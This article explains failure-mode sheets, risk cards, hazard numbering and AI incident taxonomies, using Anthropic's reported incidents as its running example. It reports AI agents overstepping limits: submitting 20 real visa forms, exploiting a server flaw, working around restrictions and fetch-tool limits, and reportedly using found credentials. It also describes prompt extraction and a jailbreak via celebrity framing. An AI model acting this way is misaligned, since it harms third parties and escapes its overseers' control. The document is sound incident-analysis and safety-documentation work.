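# Standard failure-mode sheets in AI audits, safety cards and incident databases

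## What a failure-mode sheet is and where it is used

A failure-mode sheet is a short document in a fixed format that describes one way a system can go wrong. A failure mode is a recurring way of failing, such as a valve sticking open, rather than a single incident. Engineers have filled in these sheets for aircraft, cars and factories since the middle of the twentieth century. People who build, examine or keep records of AI systems now write similar documents under several names, including hazard entries and risk cards (short structured descriptions of one risk of a language model). The documents are mainly meant to help auditors, developers and editors of AI incident databases tell whether they are talking about the same problem.

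### The engineering worksheet

The best-known format is the failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) worksheet. The US military published a procedure for the analysis in 1949. NASA's contractors were using versions of it by the early 1960s, and Ford introduced it to car-making after the scandal over Pinto fuel tanks that caught fire in rear collisions.

An FMEA team first lists the functions a design has to perform, then works out how each could fail. A function might not happen at all, happen too much or too little, come and go, or happen when nobody wants it. Each possible failure gets its own row, where the team enters, in order, the cause, the effect (often at several levels, from the part itself up to the whole machine), how somebody would notice the failure, and the action the team proposes.

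The team reasons forward, from a part to the machine. Fault tree analysis, a related method, starts from the accident and works back. To keep the work manageable, the team usually assumes that only one failure happens at a time and that the part's inputs are normal.

Here are two rows for an aircraft's brakes, turned on their side so that they fit the page. The ranks are invented for illustration.

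| Column | Brake leak | Wear indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Carry hydraulic pressure to the left brake | Show how worn the brake pads are |
| Failure mode | Fluid leaks from one channel into another | Pointer sticks at "worn" |
| Cause | A rubber seal has lost its shape | Dirt in the mechanism |
| Effect | No braking on the left wheel; the aircraft may leave the runway | Mechanics replace sound pads |
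| Detection | Flight computer shows a low-pressure warning | Mechanic happens to measure the pads by hand |
| Action | Add an independent second channel | Clean the indicator at each service |
| Severity | 10 | 3 |
| Occurrence | 2 | 4 |
| Detection rank | 3 | 5 |
| Product | 60 | 60 |

The last line is the risk priority number, which many teams use to decide what to fix first:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

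Each rank usually runs from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. For detection, a 10 means that people will almost certainly miss the failure until it has done damage. The leak scores 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 and the indicator scores 3 × 4 × 5 = 60, so a team that sorts its list by the product will treat a possible crash and a wasted set of brake pads as equally urgent.

Multiplying the ranks is a problem because they give only an order. An occurrence rank of 4 means "more often than 3", but multiplication makes sense only if it also means "twice as often as 2", which it does not. Numbering the top step of the severity scale 12 instead of 10 would keep the steps in the same order, but the leak would then score 72 and move to the top of the list. If instead the steps of the occurrence scale were numbered 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and so on, the indicator would score 75 and the leak would still score 60. The brakes are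 the same in each case. Multiplying real probabilities by real costs would give an expected loss, which is a meaningful quantity.

Multiplying also magnifies small disagreements, some more than others. If a colleague ranks occurrence one step higher in both rows, the leak's score rises from 60 to 90, but the indicator's rises only to 75. A better warning light that lowers the leak's detection rank from 3 to 1 brings the leak's score down to 20, well below the indicator's, although the crash would be just as bad. The thousand possible combinations of three ranks also yield only 120 different scores, and 24 of those combinations score exactly 60.

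Defenders of the risk priority number can fairly reply that a rough sort of several hundred rows is better than none, and that sensible teams look at any row with a top severity rank, even if the product of its three ranks is low. Still, in 2019 a joint American and German handbook for the car industry replaced the number with an "action priority". The team looks up the three ranks in a table that gives a priority of high, medium or low and counts severity most.

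The occurrence rank is especially unreliable for AI. On a common scale, the lowest rank means that similar products have run for many hours with no known cases of the failure. A developer about to release a new model has few such hours to go on.

### Twenty visa applications

An AI case shows how well the worksheet's terms work outside a brake system. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by the company's Claude models during tests and internal work. Anthropic sorted these actions into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool.

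Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. The details of the form case therefore come from others. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the fullest account. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August.

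A State Department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that the department received one application in May and 19 in August, all for non-immigrant visas and all through its public form. The department processed none of them, and the official said its systems were never hacked or compromised. Anthropic discovered this and other incidents in late September. It told the State Department on 8 October, the day before it published its report.

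Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a model submitting forms to an unnamed government website "instead of stopping before submission". This is probably the same event Hoefer describes, but Hoefer places the error earlier, when the model left the practice page for the live one. The Associated Press wording suggests that the model was free to fill in the form and went wrong only by submitting it. To prevent a repeat, a developer working from Hoefer's account would block live government sites, while one working from the Associated Press story would add a check before any submission.

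### Hazard, failure mode, cause, effect, incident, near miss

These six words overlap in ordinary speech, and the visa forms are a good way to pull them apart.

A hazard is a source of possible harm, whether or not harm has followed. Here the hazard was that a model had access to the live internet and could reach a public form that officials act on. That hazard existed before May, and it would have existed even if the practice page had loaded every time.

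The failure mode is a general description of what the model did, and it can be narrow or wide. "Submits the live form when the practice form is missing" is narrow. Anthropic's own category, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, is wider. It also covers a case from July in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. No practice page had gone missing in that case; Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic's term "persistence" is wider still. It means that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping", and according to Fortune it covers most of the behaviours in the report. The visa forms and the police tip are therefore examples of the same failure mode or of two different ones, depending on how wide the description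 is.

Persistence could equally go in the column for causes. Engineers list the end state as the failure mode and the process that led to it as the cause. When a beam breaks from metal fatigue, the break is the failure mode and the fatigue is the cause. For the visa forms, the immediate cause was a page that did not load. The underlying cause was whatever in the model's training made it look for another way to finish, and Anthropic treated that as the thing to repair when it said it was modifying its training. The inner workings of a language model are much harder to inspect than a brake seal, which an engineer can cut open, and a word such as "persistence" may be a name for the pattern more than an explanation of it.

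The effect is that a government department received 20 false applications, none of which it processed. An FMEA team would rank severity by the worst consequence the failure could plausibly have had, not by that outcome alone. The detection rank would be poor because the first application was submitted in May and Anthropic didn't discover it until late September.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. By these definitions, the visa forms look like a near miss, but others who agree on the facts may classify the event differently. Curi and colleagues report that the White House task force on advanced AI spoke of "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. Under guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026, an AI agent's significant uninstructed action against its operator's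 controls is an incident even if it affects nobody outside the developer. Hoefer thinks the visa forms look much like that kind of case.

The event is also hard to fit under the rule of one failure at a time, because the practice page failed and then the model failed in its response. An analyst who assumed normal inputs while filling in the model's row would have assumed a working practice page, and might never have recorded this failure.

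### Who writes the descriptions and who reads them

Descriptions of AI failures appear mainly in three kinds of document. One is the safety card, which the developer writes as part of the model card or system card it publishes about a new model. The safety card deals with known failures, tests, safeguards and remaining risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is typical. It covers safety tests run before release, the models' behaviour when users try to break the company's usage policy, "reward hacking" (earning a good score on a task without doing what the task was for), safety when the models operate a computer or write code, and a wider assessment of misalignment (aims or conduct at odds with what the developer intended). The readers are business customers, researchers, journalists and officials. Since Anthropic publishes a card with each release, a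 card is mostly a forecast of what the model may do in use, based on its behaviour in tests. The October report was an attempt to publish more often than the cards allow.

In an external audit, outsiders examine an AI system or its developer and write up their findings. The report is primarily for the developer, who has to act on the findings, but also for regulators and customers if the findings become public. Auditors need more than a developer's summary because they have to check whether it is right, and one way to help them is to release the raw record. In its September 2026 assessment of some earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic described editing a transcript to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger signs that it was dealing with real systems, but the model still attacked. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could build on its analysis, and outsiders can now dispute its interpretation.

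Incident databases record events that have already happened. The best known is the AI Incident Database, whose founder describes its history in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026). He began work on it in late 2018 with aviation in mind, an industry that became safe by archiving and studying its accidents, while AI companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because they had no shared record of them. The volunteers and staff editors who write the entries work outside the companies whose systems fail, so they often know far less about the cause than the developer does. Researchers, engineers, teachers and reporters use the entries. The *Guardian*, for example, relied on the database's analysis for a story on deepfake fraud. The variety of incidents is also a problem. McGregor mentions a camera system that mistook the lettering on a pedestrian's shirt for a licence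 plate and a chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide, and it is hard to think of a column that would be informative for both.

Companies also hold many records that they do not call incidents: user complaints, bug reports and flaw reports, in which a user or an outside researcher points out a weakness or bad behaviour. McGregor calls these "incident analogues" and thinks policymakers have neglected them.

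### No common standard

No common standard exists for describing AI failures. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has built a common framework for reporting AI incidents, and McGregor credits it with prompting work on incident standards at ETSI, a European standards body, and ISO, an international one. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, has drawn on lessons from transport, healthcare and cybersecurity to propose a deliberately high-level set of components for incident reports. The benefits it expects depend on governments, developers and researchers adopting the components widely and consistently. In June 2026, members of the US Congress introduced a bill, H.R. 9333, that would define "failure mode", "hazard", "accident", "vulnerability" and several related terms, which suggests that their meanings are not yet agreed.

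Part of the difficulty is that the communities involved want different things from a report. Security specialists are used to sharing details of a weakness so that others can fix it, while product-safety specialists document harm to people. McGregor argues that forcing either group's habits on the other slows adoption. Such delays are not unusual. American carmakers had their own FMEA standard in 1993, but merging the main American and German versions took until 2019, even though engineers could list the machines' functions in advance.

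There are three competing views on how to describe AI failures. The first is that each failure mode should have one reusable sheet with a shared identifier, so that auditors, developers and database editors can all cite the same entry for, for example, a model that submits live forms. The second is that people should first record what happened (in that example, 20 applications and a page that would not load) and only then classify it, using several taxonomies (fixed sets of categories) at once. The third is that naming failure modes draws attention to the model alone, when investigators should examine the whole system around it, including the test set-up, the website, the monitoring and the people in charge of each.

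## The case for one reusable sheet per failure mode, with a shared identifier

If every failure mode had one numbered sheet, an auditor could report that a model showed failure 212 in 6 of 200 runs. The developer could enter 212 on the safety card with the date of a fix, and a database editor could attach the same number to an incident. A company thinking of buying the model could then compare the three documents without working out whether "persistence", "sandbox escape" and "unauthorised form submission" are names for one problem.

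Developers already reuse risk descriptions, but they do it badly. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) analysed 450,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Only 14% of the cards mentioned risks, and 96% of those repeated risk text from a set of 2,672 cards. If the developers had cited a numbered sheet instead, readers could have seen where the text came from, and an editor could have corrected it for every card by correcting the sheet. Developers could still cite a sheet without considering whether it applies to their model.

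### The software precedent

In the 1990s, companies that sold scanners for software security flaws each had their own names for the same flaws, so a customer with two scanners could not easily tell whether both had found the same one. In 1999 MITRE, an American non-profit, launched Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list with a number for each known flaw. A CVE number belongs to one flaw in particular products. For example, CVE-2014-0160 is Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL that let strangers read parts of a server's memory.

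MITRE also keeps the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of the kinds of mistake that programmers make. Heartbleed and thousands of flaws in unrelated programs are cases of CWE-125, reading outside the block of memory set aside for the data. An administrator looks up the CVE number to find out which versions have the flaw and which update to install, while a programmer looks up the CWE number to learn how to avoid the mistake. CWE entries form a hierarchy. CWE-125 falls under a broader entry for memory errors and has narrower entries below it for reading past the end of the block and reading before its start.

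A failure-mode sheet corresponds to a CWE entry, since it describes a kind of failure independently of any one product. A record that one version of one model fails in that way would correspond to a CVE number, and an event such as the visa applications would correspond to a break-in.

The comparison is weaker for AI because nobody can point to the lines of code that make a language model submit a live form, as programmers can for Heartbleed. Installing an update removed Heartbleed from a system, but retraining a model may only make the behaviour rarer. Whether two models have "the same" failure therefore depends heavily on the sheet's wording.

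### Risk cards

The risk card is the closest format to a CWE entry for language models. Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* because they thought taxonomies of harm were too broad to guide the assessment of one product, and model cards were too narrow. Many models share the same risks, and their developers could pool what they know, so each risk gets its own card.

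One of their two printed examples is about prompt extraction, in which a user gets a chatbot to reveal the hidden instructions its developer gave it.

| Field | What the writer enters | Entry for prompt extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Title | A short name | Prompt extraction |
| Description | A definition, where the risk arises and which groups it affects | A model reveals proprietary information about its prompt or configuration |
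| Categorisation | Codes from existing taxonomies | W2.2, inferring private information; S5.1, information harms |
| Harm types | Pairs of someone at risk and a kind of harm | Developer, social; developer, financial; provider, legal |
| Harm references | Publications, real cases, places where the harm is illegal | A blog post and a tweet about the technique |
| Actions required for harm | What has to happen before anyone suffers | An outsider extracts the information, recognises it as genuine and acts on it |
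| Sample prompt and output | An exchange that shows the failure | A request for the first 50 words of the prompt, which the model grants |
| Notes | Anything else | Blank |

The W codes come from a taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, and the S codes from a taxonomy of harms from algorithms by Renee Shelby and colleagues. A writer should list every code that fits, or record that none does.

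Derczynski and colleagues name five groups who could be at risk: the model's provider, developers, readers of the text, its publishers, and outside groups it describes. They take five kinds of harm from Shelby's taxonomy and add legal harm. Pairing people with harms is useful because the same text can hurt different people under different conditions. On the card for hate speech, readers and the targeted group can suffer from the text itself, but the publisher is at legal risk only if it publishes the text without disavowing it. A company that screens everything before publication could use that card to see that it has protected itself but still exposed the employees who do the screening.

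The two printed cards also contain small errors. "Psychological" and "financial" harm appear on them but not in the list of six. The hate speech card has the code for stereotyping, while the accompanying text puts it under demeaning social groups. The format relies on strangers to classify risks consistently, but its own designers were not entirely consistent across two cards.

Derczynski and colleagues set four principles for the cards. "Risk-centric" means each card covers a risk rather than a model or dataset, so people can reuse it. "Participatory" means anyone may add or edit cards, so a few laboratories don't decide which risks count. "Dynamic" means cards can change, merge or split as new risks appear. "Qualitative" means people should judge a model's output themselves, because automatic tests miss some harmful text, flag some harmless text and go out of date. They cite filters that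 treated every message containing "toot" as profane, which became a problem on Mastodon, a social network where "toot" meant a post.

The first principle fits a shared numbering scheme well. The next two are a problem for it, because an auditor who cites a card needs it to mean the same thing a year later. Derczynski and colleagues also welcome several cards on one harm from different points of view, and cards at different levels of detail, such as "hate speech" and "misogyny". Their cards have titles but no numbers, so anyone who wanted to cite them reliably would have to add a number, a version history and a record of which cards replaced which.

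Auditors are the main intended users. An auditor first records what the product does and the exact model, version and settings under test, then picks the cards that fit. A tool for writing fiction, for example, may not need the card on false claims. The auditor then chooses assessors who know the subject and, preferably, do not work for the model's provider. For each card they plan an approach, probe the model by hand to an agreed depth and record both the prompts that produced the problem and those that did not. They should treat the card's sample prompt as a starting point, since it may no longer work. Afterwards the auditor writes a report and adds any new findings to the shared cards.

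Developers could attach a set of cards to each model they release, and Derczynski and colleagues hoped policymakers would use the cards to set minimum standards. Manual assessment is expensive, and reading harmful output for hours is hard on the assessors. Derczynski and colleagues also warned that a company might treat a completed card as a substitute for fixing the problem.

### Leaving out the model's name

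Derczynski and colleagues advise against naming the model that produced a sample output, because models change quickly and an output soon stops being typical of the model it came from. Omitting the name also makes a card slightly less useful to someone who wants to misuse a particular product. For their own first set of cards, they listed the models they had used, including OpenAI's text-davinci-003, but not which model produced which output. Those models are now several generations old, so Derczynski and colleagues were right about how quickly the examples would age.

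Rao and colleagues object that the advice makes risk cards unsuitable for assessing a whole model, and that one model would need many cards. They give the example of two image generators, one trained on pornographic images and the other on safe images. A general card on explicit pictures would not distinguish them, although a buyer would want to know the difference.

That is a good objection to using risk cards alone, but it is weaker if an auditor cites the card in a report that names the model. The buyer can then read the general description in the card and the result for each generator in the report. CWE leaves out product names for the same reason. The date and model version still have to appear somewhere, or nobody can repeat the test.

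### The collection since 2023

Few people seem to have accepted the invitation to edit the cards. The collection was last changed in May 2024, according to *Language Model Risk Cards*, its entry in the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms. By March 2025, 30 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it and eight had copied it.

The cards have seen more use in garak, an open-source program that tests language models for weaknesses. Eight of its tests are based on risk cards, including those for bullying, slurs and quack medicine. Each test links to its card and carries a tag such as "risk-cards:lmrc:bullying", which works much like the number the cards lack. Seven of the eight also have codes from a separate database of AI flaws. Derczynski created garak, so this is not independent adoption, but it shows that software can connect a written description, a test and a second classification.

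Much of a card's content can be lost when it is turned into an automated test. In garak, the quack medicine test is a single question about one dubious treatment. For the card on anthropomorphism (encouraging people to think of an AI system as human), garak searches the model's reply for first-person pronouns. One of the questions is how the model likes its steak, and a model that answered "I am a computer program and I do not eat" would fail for using the word "I". Two auditors could cite the same card, one after a day of careful questioning and the other after this pronoun search, and a reader who saw only the card's tag would think their results were comparable.

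### Red Hat's hazard numbers

In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) at Red Hat, an American open-source software company, proposed a scheme that uses numbers as shared identifiers. Their Hazard-Aware System Card would cite these numbers. Unlike a risk card, it belongs to one version of one product, and it covers the filters, data connections and other software around the model.

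The part on hazards includes a hazard log, which lists potential harms that the developer found before release, for example by having testers attack the system. It also gives a probability score, which is the chance that the hazard occurs for a given input, and describes what the developer has done about each hazard. Sidhpurwala and colleagues use "hazard" to mean unexpected behaviour outside the system's intended use, which is closer to a failure mode than to a hazard in the engineering sense.

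Tying the probability to an input is sensible, because a developer can measure it without knowing who will use the product. A customer can then work out an overall rate:

overall failure rate = sum, over all kinds of input, of (share of inputs × probability of failure for that kind)

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 20% of its answers about celebrity health fads and never otherwise. If one question in 1,000 is about such fads, the overall rate is 0.001 × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000. In a fitness app where one question in ten is about them, the rate is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 in 100. The safety card shows 20% in both cases, but dangerous answers are a hundred times as common in the fitness app. It is hard to decide what counts as one kind of input. A developer who reported the score for "medical questions" instead would dilute the 20% with thousands of harmless questions about colds.

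Each hazard gets an AI Safety Hazard (ASH) number consisting of the year of discovery and a running number, such as ASH-2025-0023. The card is a machine-readable file in a fixed format, and the developer's software would fill in much of it automatically with each new build. A company could set its systems to block a release if any hazard has no recorded safeguard, and a customer could run the same check on cards from several suppliers. Software can easily copy version numbers and filter settings into a card, but a person still has to notice the common pattern in a set of complaints and name it.

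Sidhpurwala and colleagues illustrate this with an invented health chatbot, whose card is at version 1.2. Monitoring picks up a jump in complaints and downvotes. The company finds that people can get dangerous medical advice out of the chatbot by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. Its safety team judges this a new variant of a known hazard and calls it ASH-2025-0142, "Model safety bypass via social/pop-culture framing". Engineers make the safety filter more sensitive to celebrity names in medical questions and instruct the chatbot to refer people to a medical professional when wellness trends come up. After testing the changes, the company publishes version 1.3 of the card, with the new hazard in the log, updated descriptions of both safeguards and a link to an internal incident report.

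A customer could learn from the new card that the company had found a problem and responded, which is more than many customers learn now. However, the sample entry gives no failure rate from before or after the fix, and the evidence is in a report that outsiders cannot open. The entry also does not identify the known hazard that this problem is a variant of, which a CWE entry would do by linking to the broader entry.

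The two ASH numbers in the proposal are both examples. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), the source of the second set of codes in garak, is a better guide to how numbering might work in practice. AVID numbers vulnerabilities and their reports separately, so several reports can point to one vulnerability. For instance, AVID-2025-R0002 is a report that a model that rates the tone of text gave biased ratings to the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]". The report names the model and cites a tweet from March 2022.

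*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities on AVID's website, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, two of them from 2025. By comparison, organisations issue tens of thousands of CVE numbers a year. AVID has had a workable format since 2022, so the problem is probably that too few people have a reason to use it. Software companies' customers rely on CVE numbers to decide what to update, but AI developers' customers have no similar use for an AVID number.

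### A sheet for the visa forms

A complete sheet for the failure behind the visa applications needs a cause. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) adds to the usual account by reporting that the practice page failed to load "or was closed by the model". Cross writes for a small news site, so the sheet below attributes this detail to the article. The sheet is an illustration that combines the fields of a risk card with those of Red Hat's hazard log. Its number is invented, and Anthropic had no part in making the sheet.

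| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | ASH-2026-0001 (invented) |
| Title | Agent submits a live form in place of a practice form |
| Definition | An agent has the task of completing a practice form. It finds the real form on a live website and submits it, although nobody told it to use that site. |
| Not covered | Cases in which the task itself sent the agent to live pages, such as the false police tip |
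| Where it can arise | Tests and training in which an agent has a browser and access to the live internet |
| Taxonomy codes | No good fit; the W and S codes mostly cover harmful text and harms to social groups |
| Who could suffer, and how | Agency staff: wasted time. Real applicants: delays. Anyone whose details the agent enters: a false record. Developer: legal action. |
| Evidence | 20 incomplete applications to the US State Department, one in May 2026 and 19 in August; the department processed none |
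| Reported cause | According to Cross, the practice page failed to load or the model closed it |
| Conditions for harm | The agent can reach the live site, the site accepts forms from the public, and nobody approves the submission first |
| Test | Build a copy of the live site and let the agent reach it, with the real internet switched off. Remove the practice page in half the runs. Count submissions to the copy. |
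| Example of a failure | The practice page returns an error. The agent searches for the form by name, opens the copy of the live site, fills in the form and submits it. (Invented) |
| Probability | Unknown |
| Detection | Daily check of every form sent to an address outside the test |
| Safeguards | Block live sites; require a person's approval before submission; tell the agent to stop and report a missing page |
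| Broader sheet | Agent works around a restriction instead of stopping |
| Model | Left to the audit reports and incident records that cite the sheet |

The probability is unknown because we have a count of 20 submissions but not the number of runs in which the practice page was missing. The model failed half the time if the page was missing in 40 runs, but only once in 2,000 runs if it was missing in 40,000. The test keeps the practice page in place for half the runs because, if Cross is right, the agent may close a working page and look for another.

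The sheet has no row for what Anthropic did afterwards. Cross reports that the company switched off live internet access for agents in internal tests. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the company told the White House task force the activity had stopped. These facts belong on Anthropic's own card because another developer's agents could still fail in the same way.

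The hardest decision was how broadly to define the failure mode. Cross also describes incidents at OpenAI, including one in which an agent reportedly used credentials it had found online to reach Census Bureau data. That incident did not involve practice forms, so OpenAI could not cite this sheet for it. Both companies could cite a broader sheet, but a tester would learn much less from it about what to build. A hierarchy like CWE's would allow both, with the broad sheet for counting and the narrow one for testing, if somebody maintains the links.

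### Overlapping numbers

Sidhpurwala and colleagues would like a central committee to issue ASH numbers. Until one exists, they propose that each developer issue its own. They concede that this could quickly lead to confusion, overlapping numbers and misinformation about what a hazard is and which products it affects, but they think it is better than having no numbers.

Two developers could both issue ASH-2026-0001 for unrelated failures, because the format doesn't identify the issuer. A simple fix is to add the developer's name or give each developer a block of numbers. CVE already works in roughly this way, with hundreds of organisations, including Red Hat, issuing CVE numbers under common rules.

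It is harder to stop two developers from giving different numbers to the same failure. In software, two teams found the Heartbleed bug independently, and it received a second number, CVE-2014-0346, which the CVE list now marks as a duplicate. The editors could resolve this because both numbers referred to the same code. If Anthropic had a number for "submits sensitive forms" and OpenAI had one for "acts on live sites during tests", an editor would have to compare the wording, ask both companies for examples and probably redraw one of the definitions. Developers can issue the numbers themselves, but an independent editor needs the authority to merge them. Otherwise, a count of ASH numbers would mostly reflect how finely each company divides its failures.

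### Help for attackers

A detailed sheet can also help attackers reproduce the failure. Derczynski and colleagues accept that malicious users could work backwards from the sample prompts to produce harmful text on a large scale. As precautions, they leave out the model's name and print only a few illustrative prompts. Leaving out the name offers little protection, since an attacker can try the prompts on every popular model.

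In reply, Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that publishing open-source code led people to find flaws sooner and fix them faster, although critics had warned that it would help attackers. They would publish a system's design, its test methods and its hazards in general terms, and share working attack prompts and exact filter settings only with trusted people.

The history of disclosing software flaws is only partly reassuring. Researchers usually wait to publish a flaw until an update is ready, and everyone who installs the update is safe. But fixing one chatbot doesn't protect the others, so a sheet that applies to all models will describe an attack that still works on some of them. Even a general description can be enough for someone to try the attack. For example, anyone who reads the title of the invented sheet ASH-2025-0142 knows to try a medical question that mentions a celebrity.

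The danger of publishing details varies between failures, so a single rule on secrecy would be a mistake. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the visa-form sheet, because the form was public and no one had to trick the model. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic had good reason to withhold the organisation's name, but a sheet on that kind of behaviour would not need it. When a failure involves prompts that defeat a safety filter, auditors need those dangerous prompts to run the test. Red Hat's software can produce an internal and a public version of the same card, and a sheet could work the same way, with the prompts in the restricted version. An auditor could then request the prompts by number.

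## The case for recording the event first and classifying it in several ways

When two developers number the same failure differently, an editor has to reconcile their definitions. The editors of the AI Incident Database avoid most of that work by numbering events instead. For example, an editor can record that twenty visa applications arrived at the State Department before people agree on whether the cause was "persistence" or a badly built test. Others can add those descriptions later, and the descriptions don't have to match.

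In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, McGregor (2021) explains that reasonable people can have good grounds for reporting or classifying the same incident differently. The database therefore accepts several reports on each incident, and several taxonomies, instead of offering "one canonical source of truth".

The visa forms show why recording the event first could help. Hoefer and the Associated Press seem to place the model's error at different moments. Anyone writing a failure-mode sheet has to choose between them before writing the definition, but a database editor can file both articles under one incident number and let readers compare them.

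### From a news report to a numbered incident

A record begins when somebody submits a report, typically an article from the popular, trade or academic press. An editor decides whether the report describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* explains that a new incident gets a permanent number, and later reports on the same event go under that number. Incident 1695, for example, concerns an AI transcription tool that added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to an Australian patient's medical record. The editor's title includes the word "reportedly", and the record links to a broadcaster's story.

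That caution is part of the database's definition of an incident, which covers alleged harm and near harm in which an AI system is "implicated", so an editor does not have to wait for a court or a developer to establish what happened.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) lists CVE, the numbered list of software flaws, as one of the models for the database. Unlike CVE, which gives a flaw one number however many break-ins exploit it, the database numbers similar incidents separately. It has separate entries, 1690 and 1697, for two American police officers who reportedly used the same company's licence-plate readers to follow women they knew. Anyone counting such cases needs a label that connects the two records. The cameras seem to have worked as designed both times, so an engineer looking for a malfunction would find none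 to record on a worksheet.

Deciding how many events to record still takes judgement. The visa forms could be one incident, two (May and August) or twenty, and an editor could also put them in a single record with the false police tip, since Anthropic disclosed them together. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether to count repeats of one failure once or many times among the unsolved problems.

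The database also seems to have fewer points of view on each event than it once did. Around its launch it held 1,174 articles on 77 incidents, according to *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*, or about 15 per incident. By September 2026, report ID numbers had reached 7,977 and incident ID numbers 1,697. If few of those numbers are unused, that is fewer than five reports per incident.

### The CSET framework: what harm, and whether it happened

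The taxonomies come from outside contributors, who are responsible for their own labels. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three in use.

CSET's framework is for people who want to know who was harmed and how. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) defines AI harm by four elements, all of which must be present: an entity (a person, place or thing), harm or potential harm to it, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The harm must be one that would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour, so it is not enough that a machine involved in the event has an AI component.

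Annotators then classify harm by whether it is tangible and, separately, by whether it occurred. Tangible harm is material, such as an injury, lost income or a damaged car, while intangible harm includes psychological suffering and damage to a reputation. A "harm event" is harm that definitely occurred, and a "harm issue" is harm that did not occur but had a reasonable probability of occurring. A near miss is a harm issue in which the harm was imminent.

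Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible from intangible harm because observers are more likely to agree on tangible harm. A third party can check a broken arm weeks later. An observer can see a child cry at a violent YouTube video but can't see the harm, which might also have occurred without tears. One event can include both kinds. The Dutch tax authority's software wrongly flagged thousands of families for childcare benefit fraud. The resulting debts were tangible harm, and the disproportionate accusations against immigrant families were bias, which CSET counts as intangible.

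Two annotators label each incident independently, and colleagues review their work. Because the event stays in the database whatever they decide, readers can count incidents with or without applying CSET's definition of AI harm. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show 43 incidents with differential treatment by race, of which 37 meet the definition. A reader who thinks the definition is too strict can look up the other six.

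### Goals, Methods and Failures: why the system failed

*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) introduces Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), a taxonomy for engineers who want technical causes. It is built around how much outsiders know about a system. They nearly always know its goal, often know or can work out its methods, and seldom know exactly why it failed. Annotators therefore mark each label "known", meaning almost certain, or "potential", meaning probable. They also attach the passage that supports the label and can explain their reasoning in a comment.

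Incident 72 shows the procedure. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them".

1. The annotator takes the goal, translation, straight from the news reports.
2. A search for earlier incidents with that goal finds a gender bias in Google Translate and a Chinese app that produced a racial slur.
3. Experts contribute what they know about translation systems, including their trouble with languages that have little training data.
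4. From all this the annotator infers the methods (a neural network and distributional learning, which is learning meaning from the company words keep).
5. The annotator then infers the causes: distributional bias and limited training data.

Looking at earlier incidents is sensible when a report has no technical detail, but it can spread mistakes. If one annotator guessed wrongly about Google Translate, the next may treat the guess as a precedent. A reviewer who checks the attached passages and comments can trace the error.

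### The MIT taxonomies: who caused it, and what kind of risk

The two MIT taxonomies come from the AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks that researchers extracted from published documents. The causal taxonomy has three fields: the entity that caused the risk (AI, human or other), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains, such as misinformation or privacy and security, which contain 23 subdomains in the version the database uses.

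Simon Mylius generated the AI Incident Database's labels automatically. On the database's MIT page, the counts for each causal field add up to 988 incidents. AI is the main cause in 699 of them and humans in 281.

A scheme made for risks, which have not happened yet, can fit actual incidents awkwardly. The entity field, for instance, records which party a document presents as the main cause. When a record contains several news stories, the entry may depend on which story the software gives the most weight.

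### The visa forms under each taxonomy

The labels below are an illustration and do not come from the database.

| Taxonomy | Field | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Tangible harm | Harm issue | The State Department processed none of the applications, but false ones could have wasted staff time |
| CSET | Entity | State Department | It received the forms |
| CSET | Direct link to AI | Yes | The model submitted them |
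| CSET | Developer's test in operational conditions | Yes | The model could reach live websites |
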